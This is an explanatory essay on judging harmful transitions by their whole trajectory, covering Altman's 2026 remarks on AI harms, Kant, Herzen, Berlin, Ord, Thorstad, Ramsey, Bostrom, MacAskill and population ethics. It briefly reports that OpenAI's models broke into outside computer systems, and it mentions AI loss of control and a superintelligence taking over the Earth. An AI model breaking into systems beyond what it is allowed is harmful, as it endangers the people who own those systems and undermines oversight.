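# When early harm is said to pay off later: how to judge a transition by its whole trajectory

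## What does it mean to say that early harm will pay off later?

People sometimes defend a serious harm now on the grounds that it will lead to a larger good later. Governments have defended forced industrialisation this way, revolutionaries have defended civil war, and surgeons use the same reasoning every day. The most extreme versions concern humanity as a whole, and claim that a catastrophe, or a long period of misery or emptiness, would be acceptable if a much better future followed. Whether such an argument succeeds depends partly on facts (whether the good future arrives and whether the harm brought it about) and partly on ethics (whether it is permissible for some people to bear a loss so that others gain).

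A mild version of this claim made news in October 2026. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*. He was asked how his view of AI rules differed from that of Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. By bad things he meant hacks, scams and other misuse, and he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. Over the preceding summer, OpenAI's own models had broken into outside computer systems.

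Altman also said the world should take on "bounded risks" but refuse the "really catastrophic risk". *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he put "a serious loss of control to AI" among the risks he rejects, and that he had earlier called a 10 percent risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade unacceptable. Although he does not accept a catastrophe for the sake of what might follow it, his remark has the same structure as the extreme arguments. He expects the bad things to happen "as society figures out the resilience", which places the harm in a period of adjustment and most of the benefit after it.

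### Transitions, trajectories and dead zones

A *transition* is a large change from one state of the world to another, including the period between them. A *trajectory* is how well things go at each moment over the whole time in question. Comparing only the first and last moments can leave out most of what happened. Two countries may start equally poor and end equally rich, even though one of them went through thirty years of famine in between.

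A *dead zone* is a stretch of a trajectory in which little or nothing of value exists, because most people have died or live badly, or because their successors have not yet arrived. Examples would include the decades after a war that killed most of the world's population, or an empty interval between the end of humanity and the arrival of whatever beings came next. The phrase is not an established philosophical term.

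We judge whether a transition does harm or good by comparing it with the *baseline*, which is what would have happened without it. People often compare it with the present instead, and this can reverse the answer. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year in some country, and a programme would kill 4,000 more in its first year but end the disease from the second year on. If the disease would otherwise have continued indefinitely, the programme will have saved as many lives as it took by the end of the fifth year, and it will save 1,000 more each year after that. But if a vaccine already in trials would have ended the disease after three years anyway, the programme saves 2,000 lives, in the second and third years, and kills 4,000 people.

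*Expected value* accounts for uncertainty by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Over twenty years, and again without the vaccine, the programme is certain to cause 4,000 deaths and will save 19,000 lives if it works. If it has an even chance of working, it saves 9,500 lives in expectation, for an expected net gain of 5,500. If it has one chance in ten, it saves 1,900 in expectation, for an expected net loss of 2,100, even though the promised benefit is the same. This calculation treats all the lives as interchangeable, which is a disputed moral assumption.

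### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument that early harm will pay off has five premises.

1. There will be a loss.
2. A larger gain will follow.
3. The loss causes the gain, or at least makes it possible.
4. No less harmful route leads to the gain.
5. It is permissible to weigh the gain against the loss.

Advocates can be right that a transition will cause an early loss but badly misjudge its size. For example, engineers might tell the people of a valley that a dam will flood twenty farms, only for the water to rise further than they calculated and flood two hundred. The farmers would have agreed to a much smaller loss than the one they suffered. Altman's position depends heavily on getting the size right, since he would accept only risks "that we understand". People understand a risk only if they know the most they could lose. If they only guessed at that limit, his argument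 doesn't support taking the risk.

The later gain may never arrive. For example, a firm might halve its wages for three years to build a factory, and then nobody buys the product. Altman's "orders of magnitude" is a forecast about what millions of people will do with a changing technology, and the case for tolerating the hacks and scams depends on how reliable that forecast is.

A gain can also follow a loss without being caused by it. Suppose a port burns down, and fifty years later the city is rich because a railway has reached it. The railway would have come without the fire, but someone might still credit the fire because it cleared the old streets. Anyone who argues from history can make this mistake, because the loss and the gain are both in the record, while the historian has to infer the link between them.

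A surgeon who amputates a leg that antibiotics would have healed fails the requirement that no less harmful route exists, so the operation is not justified even though it saved the patient's life. Much of the disagreement over Altman's remark is about this requirement. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* that Altman contrasted his own view with the idea that "a single lab in San Francisco" should hold the technology and dole out its benefits, which he called a "completely unacceptable trade-off". Some hacks and scams look acceptable next to that alternative, but there are others. Anthropic answered that the rules it proposes would apply only to the most advanced systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. Amodei has also proposed a regulator, modelled on the American aviation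 authority, that could block the release of unsafe models. Altman has himself backed some regulation and a slowdown in development. It is therefore more useful to compare his preferred rules with the strictest ones that would still preserve most of the benefits than with a monopoly.

Even if the facts show that an early harm would bring a larger later gain, it may be wrong to cause the harm. Suppose a magistrate could stop a riot that would kill dozens of people, but only by hanging an innocent man. Most people still think the magistrate must not do it. A related objection is about who decides. In Sunil's report of the reactions to Altman, Florida governor Ron DeSantis objected to letting "a handful of tech oligarchs" decide for everyone else. Better figures on the benefits of AI would not answer that objection, because it is about who makes the decision.

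The argument depends on every one of its premises, so modest doubts add up quickly. If someone gives each of the four factual claims an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. This figure leaves out any doubt about whether the weighing is permissible at all.

### Who pays and who gains

How hard it is to justify the weighing depends on whether the people who bear the loss are the people who receive the gain.

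In surgery, the person who is harmed is also the person who benefits. The patient endures the wound and weeks in bed, then is able to walk. It therefore makes sense to say that the benefit compensates for the pain, and the surgeon can ask for the patient's consent beforehand. Some writers on AI use risky surgery as a model for the whole technology.

Forced saving puts the harm and the benefit on different generations. A government holds down wages and rations food, invests the proceeds in railways and power stations, and leaves a richer country to people who are now children or not yet born. A young worker may live long enough to see some of the return, but an old one will not, and nothing that happens in fifty years can compensate a person who died hungry in the meantime. Nor can the unborn agree to the arrangement. The case for forced saving therefore rests on the claim that the gain to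 some people is large enough to justify the loss to others, which needs a different defence from the surgeon's.

With replacement, the gap is wider still: humans die out, and different beings, perhaps digital minds, live well afterwards.

Real proposals mix these cases, and collective nouns make the mixture hard to see. In Altman's phrase, "the world" accepts bad things for the benefits of AI, as though the people harmed would be the ones who benefit. But a pensioner who loses her savings to an automated scam may not be among those whom AI cures of a disease. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, took the remark to mean "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". That is uncharitable, since Altman was talking about benefits to the public at large, but Marcus does identify a gap, because the phrase doesn't specify who loses and who gains. "Humanity" needs the same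 care. "Humanity will suffer for a century and then flourish" makes the century sound like surgery, where the person who suffers is the one who benefits, though hardly anyone alive at the start of the century would be alive at the end of it.

### Kant, Herzen and Berlin on the sacrificed generations

Philosophers have long been uneasy about this arrangement. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argued that human reason can develop fully only in the species, since a single life is too short, and that progress therefore needs a long series of generations, each passing on what it has learned. The earlier generations toil to lay the foundations of a building, and "only the latest of the generations should have the good fortune" to live in it. Kant called this "strange" and "puzzling", but he thought it necessary for a species of reasoning creatures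 who each die while the species goes on. His builders also laboured "unintentionally", without knowing what they were building. Kant was explaining how progress comes about, and it would be a considerable step from there to saying that rulers may force earlier generations to work for later ones.

Other parts of the essay make it harder to use in defence of sacrifice. Kant held that war and exhaustion eventually drive states into a league that keeps the peace, but he added that they could have used reason to form one at the start, "with far less sad experience". A less harmful route was therefore available, even if he did not expect states to take it. He also wrote that Rousseau was "not far wrong" to prefer the life of savages, so long as humanity has not reached the last stage of its climb. On that view, progress that stalls halfway may be worse than no progress at all. Kant thought experience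 tells us "something, but very little" about whether humanity will reach that last stage, because we have observed only a short part of the path.

Alexander Herzen, a mid-nineteenth-century Russian radical, was much angrier. In *From the Other Shore* he asked who we are working for if progress is the goal. *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous* (Maden, 2023) quotes the passage, in which Herzen compares the living to caryatids, carved figures used as columns, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". An infinitely remote goal, Herzen says, is "no goal, only a deception". In Kant's picture, a last generation at least gets to live in the building. If the goal keeps receding, every generation works for later ones and none enjoys the result.

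Herzen accepted effort on behalf of the future, and even upheaval (elsewhere in the same book he welcomes the destruction of the old order), but he demanded that a goal be closer and offer "at the very least the laborer's wage, or pleasure in work performed". Much ordinary progress passes this test, because when each generation lives somewhat better than the last, each gets something for itself while it works for its successors. Trajectories with a deep trough in the middle fail, and a dead zone fails outright, because the people in it get nothing or there are no people in it. The weak point of the test is the word "infinitely". A goal thirty years away is remote but not infinitely so, and Herzen's image does not show how remote a goal must be before it becomes a deception.

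Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, took up Herzen's complaint after a century that had provided many examples of it. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address he gave in Turin, Berlin (1988) argued that we can be sure only of "the reality of the sacrifice, the dying and the dead" (quoted by Maden), while the ideal for which people die remains unrealised. He added that "The eggs are broken, and the habit of breaking them grows". The Isaiah Berlin Legacy Project's *Isaiah Berlin, Alexander Herzen, and the Pursuit of the Ideal* recounts that he saw mob violence in revolutionary Petrograd as a boy, and that both his grandfathers died in the massacres that Nazis and Latvian fascists carried out in Riga in 1941. Berlin admitted that anti-totalitarian feeling coloured his reading of Herzen.

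That remark about habit suggests that the loss, like the gain, is uncertain, and that it will exceed the estimate, because people who have accepted a first sacrifice find the next one easier to accept. Berlin also doubted that the goal made sense. He thought that some great goods cannot exist together, so he considered a perfect society containing all of them "conceptually incoherent" as well as out of reach. This is a strong objection to anyone who promises perfection, but a much weaker one to someone who promises only that life will be a good deal better than it is now.

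Berlin accepted that sacrifices for short-term goals may be justified "if men's plight is desperate enough", but he rejected mass death "for the sake of distant goals". A dead zone that somebody defends by pointing to a flourishing civilisation centuries later is very close to what he rejected. Altman's harms are far from it, since they are bounded and their benefits begin almost at once.

One reply to the asymmetry, based on expected value, is that an uncertain gain should be discounted rather than ignored. People accept operations even though the pain is certain and the cure only probable. A second reply is that if many people will die without the transition, there are certain victims on both sides, and Berlin's point no longer favours holding back. Both replies seem right as far as they go, but the first requires saying how much to discount the gain. A surgeon can base that on how often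 the operation has worked on other people, but there is no such record for a gain several centuries away.

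## How do you add up the value of a whole trajectory?

Before we can discount a distant gain, we need to measure both it and the loss that comes first. The usual method is to add up the value that exists at each moment. The philosopher Toby Ord draws this as a curve in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. The curve's height at time t, v(t), is the value humanity achieves per year, and the curve stops at τ, when humanity's future ends. The total value is the area under the curve from now until τ, which equals its average height multiplied by its length. A transition's value is the area under the curve that includes it minus the area under the baseline curve, so it gains value wherever it puts the curve above the baseline and loses value wherever it puts the curve below.

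We can measure the value of a trajectory in life-years, if we assume for simplicity that all of them are equally good. Suppose a region has 10 million people today and will have 10 million a century from now. If nothing goes wrong, its people will live a billion life-years over the century. If a war cuts the population to 2 million for fifty of those years, they will live 600 million. Comparing only the end points would miss this loss of 400 million life-years. Returning to 10 million people doesn't make up for any of the loss. For that, the region would have to do better than it would have done without the war, for long enough to gain back 400 million life-years.

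The method assumes that value is roughly a quantity and that each piece of it belongs to a particular time. Order doesn't affect the total, so a century of misery followed by a century of happiness adds up to the same value as the reverse. Anyone who thinks recovery is better than decline has to add that judgement separately. Ord counts a year of life equally whenever it occurs, and he leaves personal freedoms and unbreakable rules outside the sum. His method is compatible with several views about whether future lives count, including the total view and some person-affecting views.

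### Four ways to change a trajectory

Ord describes four simple changes that an action might make to humanity's whole future. An *advancement* makes everything happen sooner by a fixed amount of time. A *speed-up* makes progress run faster by a fixed proportion. A *gain* raises the value of every later moment by a fixed amount, and an *enhancement* raises it by a fixed percentage.

The table below applies his formulas to an invented future that lasts a million years, about the typical lifespan of a species. The present level is 8 billion life-years a year, the average is 9 billion and the final level is 10 billion. Results are in billions of life-years.

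| Change | Size | Calculation with a fixed end date | Result | Result if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | 1 year | (10 − 8) × 1 | +2 | −8 |
| Speed-up | 1 percent | (10 − 9) × 0.0099 × 1 million | +9,900 | −89,100 |
| Gain | 0.1 billion a year | 0.1 × 1 million | +100,000 | does not arise |
| Enhancement | 1 percent | 0.01 × 9 × 1 million | +90,000 | does not arise |

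If humanity's end date is fixed, advancing progress by one year removes a year at the present level of value and adds a year at the final level. Assuming a fixed end date makes sense if something outside our control, such as an asteroid, will end humanity's future. But progress may bring the end closer. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. If humanity reaches every stage a year sooner, it also dies out a year sooner, so it loses a year at the present level without gaining one at the final level.

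We can treat a dip followed by a rise as a temporary loss plus whichever of the four changes the rise turns out to be. The combination isn't itself one of the four, because the dip is temporary. The total value depends heavily on which change the rise is. Suppose the dip loses 40 billion life-years. If the rise brings progress forward by one year, it adds 2 billion life-years, so it would have to bring progress forward by twenty years to make up for the loss. If the rise is a permanent gain of 0.1 billion life-years a year, it adds 2,500 times as many life-years as the dip loses.

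People who defend a harmful transition tend to describe its benefit as permanent. By Ord's test, it is permanent only if it would not have come eventually anyway. He thinks the agricultural revolution probably would have, since it happened independently in at least five parts of the world. In that case, whoever started it early only brought it forward, which Ord calls an advancement. Most scientific discoveries are also advancements, because someone else would have made them later. Improvements pass the test most easily when they save something irreplaceable or correct humanity's values before those values can no longer change.

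### A worked example

Suppose a transition causes a billion people to lose forty years of life each, a total of 40 billion life-years. If it succeeds, the world gains 1 billion life-years every year compared with the baseline. That improvement will not last forever, so we need a *hazard rate*, the chance per year that it ends. At a hazard rate of 1 percent, the improvement lasts 100 years on average, so the expected gain from success is 100 billion life-years.

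The *break-even probability* is the chance of success at which expected benefit equals expected harm. Here the harm of 40 billion is certain, while the benefit of 100 billion depends on success, so the break-even probability is 40 billion divided by 100 billion, or 40 percent.

Suppose the transition also has a 2 percent chance of permanently destroying the baseline future. With 8 billion people and the same 1 percent hazard rate, that future contains 800 billion life-years, so the expected loss is 16 billion. This raises the total harm by two-fifths, to 56 billion life-years, and the break-even probability to 56 percent.

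The hazard rate affects both sides, as the next table shows (again in billions of life-years).

| Hazard rate per year | Average duration | Gain from success | Baseline future at risk | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 50 years | 50 | 400 | 96 percent |
| 1 percent | 100 years | 100 | 800 | 56 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 200 years | 200 | 1,600 | 36 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 years | 1,000 | 8,000 | 20 percent |

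A lower hazard rate prolongs the gain from a successful transition, but it also lengthens the baseline future that could be lost if the transition fails. An advocate who cites the immense future that success would bring therefore has to count that loss as immense too. In this example, the break-even probability never drops below 16 percent, however low the hazard rate goes.

Time spent in a dead zone also does harm beyond the lives lost in it, because delaying the benefits makes them less likely to reach anyone. If the benefits begin only after fifty years and the 1 percent hazard applies throughout, the chance that anyone is still able to receive them is about 61 percent. The expected gain falls to roughly 61 billion life-years, and the break-even probability rises from 56 to about 93 percent.

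### How continuing risk shrinks the future

The philosopher David Thorstad bases an argument about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, on this effect. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, two centuries (1 − r)², and so on. If you multiply the value of each future century by the chance of reaching it and add up the results, you get v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, while at 0.1 percent it is worth nearly a thousand.

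Many people who think the future could be astronomically valuable also think the present is very dangerous. Ord, for example, has put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that these two beliefs are in tension. In his model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one additional century, because the survivors face the same danger in the next. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises that figure less than one might expect. If value grows with the square of time and the risk is 20 percent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth four and a half present centuries. If the risk is only 0.2 percent a century, the same proportional cut is worth almost 50,000.

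Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists ignoring this background risk as a common error in such calculations. Someone who multiplies a gain by a billion years makes this error unless they can explain why the hazard rate will be low enough for the gain to last that long.

The obvious explanation is that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", which will end if we get through it. Thorstad accepts that this could make survival hugely valuable, but only if the perils are short and the safety afterwards is extreme. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth sixteen centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

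The same assumption can greatly change the result of the worked example. Suppose that a successful transition adds a billion life-years a year and also lowers the hazard rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The expected total after success is then 9,000 billion life-years, against 800 billion in the baseline, and the break-even probability drops from 56 percent to less than 1 percent. So an argument for a terrible transition can depend almost entirely on the claim that "after this we shall be safe", even when most of the argument is about prosperity.

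Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety weak. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but he thinks they rarely explain how that would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. For example, if all countries merged into one, a government that now answers to 5 percent of the world's population would answer to twenty times as many people, so survival would matter at most twenty times as much to it. For China and India, which each have more than 15 percent, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more carefully that richer societies care less about extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that technology meant for safety can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it.

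Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at only one in ten thousand over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligent machine that had already taken over the Earth. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to him, agrees that humanity probably won't last without "a real game-changer". Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could be that game-changer, ending the perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the risks. His argument means that anyone who relies on a vast future has to show why the hazard rate will fall, though it doesn't prove that the rate will stay high.

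### How much should one generation give up for the next?

Economists have studied a milder form of the same problem since 1928, when Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey refused to give later well-being less weight merely because it comes later. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible". Partha Dasgupta explains the mathematics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019).

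In the simplest version, a country's output each year is a fixed fraction, μ, of its capital. It consumes part of the output and adds the rest to its capital. A parameter, η (eta), measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If η is 1, an extra loaf is worth half as much to someone whose consumption is twice as high, and if η is 2 it is worth a quarter as much. Saving a little more is worthwhile until the return on capital, μ, equals the rate at which extra consumption loses value, which is η times the growth rate of consumption. Consumption should therefore grow at a rate of μ/η. Capital has to grow at the same rate, since otherwise it would run out or pile up unused. Capital grows at the saving rate times μ, so the best saving rate is 1/η.

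If η is 1.5, this result implies that the country should save 67 percent of its income. The rate doesn't depend on the productivity of capital or the country's wealth, so a nation close to starvation should save the same share as a rich one. Using the values from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 study of climate change (an η of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1 percent), Dasgupta gets a saving rate of 98 percent, which he calls "outlandish".

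The economist Kenneth Arrow's *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) shows the source of the problem with an even simpler case. Only the first generation can invest, and every unit it gives up produces a small benefit in every later period, forever. Because its loss is finite and the gains go to infinitely many generations, any sacrifice counts as good and a larger one is always better, up to the generation's entire income. Arrow thought saving two-thirds of income would put "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He concluded, very tentatively, that we should discount later well-being by about 1 percent a year simply because it is later.

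Discounting helps less than it seems to. If capital returns 5 percent and η is 1.5, Dasgupta's formula with a 1 percent annual discount still gives a saving rate of 53 percent. The same discount makes a dead zone that begins three centuries from now count for only about a twentieth as much as one that begins today. A rule meant to protect the present generation from excessive demands would therefore also let it do terrible harm to people who live later.

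Arrow's basic idea is easier to accept. He pictured generations that recognise a duty to treat everyone equally but don't feel bound to sacrifice themselves completely to it. Philosophers would call their reason for holding back agent-relative, meaning that it gives people extra freedom to favour their own interests. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* considers this kind of reason as a possible basis for discounting, but also discusses Derek Parfit's objection that it gives us no reason to discount grave harms. Parfit's objection seems right. A parent may spend money on her own children even when it would do more good elsewhere, but it does not follow that she may poison someone else's children.

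Brian Barry argued in *Theories of justice* (1989) that calling a sacrifice "excessive" makes sense only if we already have a standard for how much people owe. Arrow relies on a widely shared intuition for this standard, but that intuition doesn't tell us where the limit lies.

John Rawls did offer a standard for how much each generation should save. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) explains that he wanted poor generations to save at a low rate and richer ones at a higher rate, because saving hurts the rich less. In his view, the purpose of saving is to build and maintain just institutions. Once a society has secured them, it need only preserve them, and its members owe their descendants no further growth. Rawls thought it a mistake to believe that a good society "must wait upon a high material standard of life".

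If saving has a finite purpose, nobody has to go hungry to make comfortable descendants even richer, which was the worst part of Ramsey's result. A finite purpose would also undercut most arguments for accepting a dead zone, since they depend on a future far grander than one whose institutions are just. But Rawls never worked out the actual saving rates, and under his principle the earliest generations still give without receiving. He called their sense of unfairness "entirely natural" but misplaced. His test was whether any generation would want those before it to have followed the same principle. Picchio accepts that test but thinks it leads to continual growth, which would bring back some of the burden Rawls was trying to limit.

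### Benefits that are always better later

Some benefits grow for as long as nobody uses them. Suppose a foundation has enough money to save 200,000 lives. If its investments grow by 5 percent a year and the cost of saving a life stays the same, it can save 210,000 by waiting a year. The same reasoning applies every year after that, so a foundation that waits whenever waiting would save more lives never saves anyone.

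A small hazard rate does not solve the problem. If the foundation has a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything, waiting still raises the expected number of lives saved by about 4 percent a year. Each decision to wait is correct by that calculation, but after five centuries of waiting, the chance that any money remains is below 1 percent. Waiting stops looking better only when the hazard rate nearly matches the growth rate, or when growth slows.

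Growth must slow down eventually. Thorstad calculates that if income per person kept growing at 2.1 percent a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. But the slowdown can be a long way off, and until then every generation has a reason to defer. This is a mathematical version of Herzen's complaint about the goal that keeps receding.

Ramsey's problem has the same trap. Dasgupta describes plans that obey Ramsey's rule for growth at every moment but save too much, so that consumption is lower at every date than it needs to be. Economists have to add a separate condition to exclude them. Sometimes no best plan exists. In David Gale's example, a cake that never grows has to feed infinitely many generations. Equal shares would be ideal because each additional bite is worth less than the one before, but dividing the cake equally among infinitely many generations would leave each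 with nothing.

The practical remedy is to name a date, or a level of wealth, at which the saving stops and the benefit begins. Otherwise, a government that imposes hardship for the sake of the future can reuse the same justification when that future arrives.

### The price of delay and the price of failure

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) extends the sum over time to everyone who could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If the people were computer simulations running on the energy of the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

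Bostrom concludes that someone who wants the largest total should care far more about whether humanity gets there than about when, even though the argument so far seems to justify almost any early harm that gets us there sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions can change the date of settlement by only years or decades. One percentage point of a billion years is 10 million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but later writers have often used it for the loss from never expanding at all, as a reference entry also titled *Astronomical waste* points out.

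Bostrom's argument weighs heavily against any transition that risks permanent failure to save time, since a small chance of losing everything is worse than centuries of delay. But it also makes a temporary dead zone seem a very small loss. A thousand empty years is a millionth of a billion-year future, so by his argument it would be worth accepting them to raise humanity's chance of survival by about one in a million. Many people will see that as a reason to distrust the argument, partly because it depends on such a small probability.

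Thorstad's model suggests another reason. The figure of 10 million years assumes that humanity will last about a billion years if it survives the near future. If the risk of extinction is instead 1 percent in every century, eliminating this century's risk adds, on average, one century of life. Accepting a thousand-year dead zone to achieve that would lose far more than it gained.

In Bostrom's sum, survival is the main thing to secure. In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers how good the future would be if we did survive. He multiplies the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, which he puts at more than 80 percent, by the value of the future if we avoid it, measured as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. He expects that share to be under 10 percent.

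Taking those as round numbers, making survival certain would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 percent of the best one, a gain of 2 percent of the best future's value. Leaving the chance of survival at 80 percent but making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent, 36 times as much. Raising that future's value from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

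Ord calls improving the surviving future an enhancement. Like a cut in existential risk, it multiplies the value of everything that comes after. The result depends on MacAskill's low figure for quality, which is a guess about what is possible. He also thinks quality is probably harder to improve than survival, so he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

Someone could use MacAskill's numbers to defend a dead zone by arguing that the civilisation after it would be slightly better than the one we would otherwise have had, but the survivors of a catastrophe might equally build a slightly worse one. If the quality of the future fell from 10 to 9 percent of the best, the loss would be as great as if humanity's chance of survival had dropped from 80 to 72 percent, even if humanity recovered completely in numbers and wealth. MacAskill also doesn't think we know which civilisation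 to aim for. He says that committing now to one particular vision of the future "would be a great mistake", and would rather reach a state he calls *viatopia*, in which existential risk is very low and many possible futures remain open.

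## Can good lives later make up for lives lost now?

Adding up life-years puts a life cut short today and a life begun centuries from now into the same total, so enough future lives can make up for the lives lost now. Whether that is right is a question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people or different numbers of people exist. Theories in this field give sharply different answers in cases like the following.

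On path A, the 8 billion people alive today live out good lives, and 80 billion people follow them. On path B, the 8 billion die early, nothing of value exists for 1,000 years, and then 800 billion people live lives as good as those on path A. In this example, a full life contains 80 good years, but the people who die early on path B get only 40. Both paths are certain, and nobody lives after either one ends. If we grant the advocate of a dead zone all these facts, any remaining objection is ethical.

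### What each theory implies

| View | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7,040 billion good years | 64,320 billion good years | B |
| Average | 80 good years each | 79.6 good years each | A |
| Critical level of 20 years | 5,280 billion | 48,160 billion | B |
| Person-affecting | Nobody loses | 8 billion people lose 40 years each | A |
| Procreation asymmetry | Nobody loses | 8 billion people lose 40 years each | A |

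On the total view, the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, whoever has it. The empty millennium doesn't lower that sum, because a year with nobody in it adds zero. Path B would equal path A if 84 billion people lived after the gap, far fewer than it includes. The 4 billion additional lives would make up for 8 billion people losing half of theirs.

The total view is attractive because it treats people equally whenever they live and easily explains why human extinction would be a loss. But it leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. On this view, path B would still be better than path A if each of the 800 billion people had only nine good years.

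The average view ranks outcomes by well-being per person. It ranks path A higher, but only by about five months per person, and the ranking reverses if the later people on path B get 80.5 good years each. The early deaths also affect the average less as more people live later. If only 8 billion people lived after the gap, the average on path B would be 60 good years, and with 800 billion it is almost 80. The average view therefore gives the verdict that most people would want, but it does so only because the early deaths slightly lower the average, which is a strange reason to prefer path A.

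On critical-level views, a new life improves the world only if it contains more than a certain amount of well-being. To value a population, we subtract that critical level from each life's well-being and add up what is left. A positive critical level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because lives barely worth living count as a loss. But it does little for the 8 billion, because Path A comes out ahead only if the critical level is above about 79.6 good years. At that level, adding someone who had 79 good years and no bad ones would make the world worse.

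On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Path B is worse for the 8 billion. It is not better for the 800 billion, since without it they would never have existed, and there is no other life with which to compare the one they have. The 80 billion people missing from path B lose nothing either, because there is nobody to suffer the loss. So path B harms 8 billion people and benefits no one. (Benefits to people already alive, such as a cure for ageing, would still count.)

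This reasoning assumes that existing cannot be better for someone than never existing. Some philosophers deny that, and if they are right, the 800 billion do benefit. The assumption also has an awkward implication. If nobody can be better off for having been created, it seems that nobody can be worse off for it either, so creating a child who will live in constant agony isn't bad for the child.

The *procreation asymmetry* is meant to fix this. It holds that the misery a person would suffer is a reason not to create them, but the happiness they would enjoy is no reason to create them. On this view, Path A is still better. But suppose one in every hundred later lives is miserable, which is a low rate by historical standards. Path B then contains 8 billion miserable people and Path A contains 800 million, and the happiness of the other 792 billion people in Path B doesn't count in its favor.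 On a strict version of the asymmetry, it would be better than either path if the 8 billion people already alive lived out their lives and had no children.

Few people welcome that conclusion, and some treat it as a reason to abandon the asymmetry. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) answers two of the philosopher Jeff McMahan's arguments against the asymmetry and concludes that neither quite works. On a weaker version of the asymmetry, happy lives can cancel out miserable ones but never give us a reason to create people. This version doesn't imply that we should go extinct, and it still counts path B as worse, because cancelling out the misery of later people doesn't make up for the 8 billion deaths.

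All five verdicts are about which outcome is better. Even someone who accepts the total view's ranking may think the 8 billion have a right not to be killed.

### People who owe their existence to the catastrophe

Parfit noticed that our choices affect who will exist as well as how well people will live. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Wars, migrations and even railway timetables change who meets whom, and when. Within a few generations, two different histories would have no people in common. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the *non-identity problem*.

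Suppose whatever killed the 8 billion also poisons the soil, so that the later people on path B get 60 good years each instead of 80. They might well resent the people who did it, but they cannot say they would have been better off without the catastrophe, because then none of them would have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to identify anyone among them whom the poisoning decision harmed.

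The same reasoning undermines the claim that later lives compensate for earlier losses. The 8 billion receive nothing, and the 800 billion had no loss to make up for. An advocate who says the future will compensate for the catastrophe can mean at most that the total comes out higher, which is the claim in dispute.

An advocate might reply that the later people would be glad the transition happened, but their gladness would be evidence only that their lives were worth living, not that the transition was worth the early harm. They would probably be glad to be alive, but so would the 80 billion people on path A, whom nobody on path B can ask. A man whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can be glad that he exists and still believe that the war that drove them there was a disaster.

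Non-identity is also a problem for people who reject path B on person-affecting grounds. They can't easily explain why it would be worse if the later people had 60 good years rather than 80, when different people would exist in each case. Parfit suggested the principle that, if the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. Someone can accept this and still reject path B, since the principle does not apply when the numbers differ. Parfit looked for a wider theory that would cover different numbers without absurd results, but never found one that satisfied him.

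### Counting everyone who has ever lived

The averages in the table leave out everyone who lived before us, and Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* how much difference including them can make. This matters for anyone who adopts the average view to avoid the total view's verdict while still holding that well-being is all that matters.

A theory is *additive* if it values a world by adding up a separate contribution from each individual. The total and critical-level views are additive. The average view isn't, because whether a new life raises the average depends on how well everyone else does. On that view, the value of adding a life therefore depends partly on what Tarsney and Thomas call the *background population*, meaning all the beings who exist whatever we choose, such as past humans, past animals and any distant aliens.

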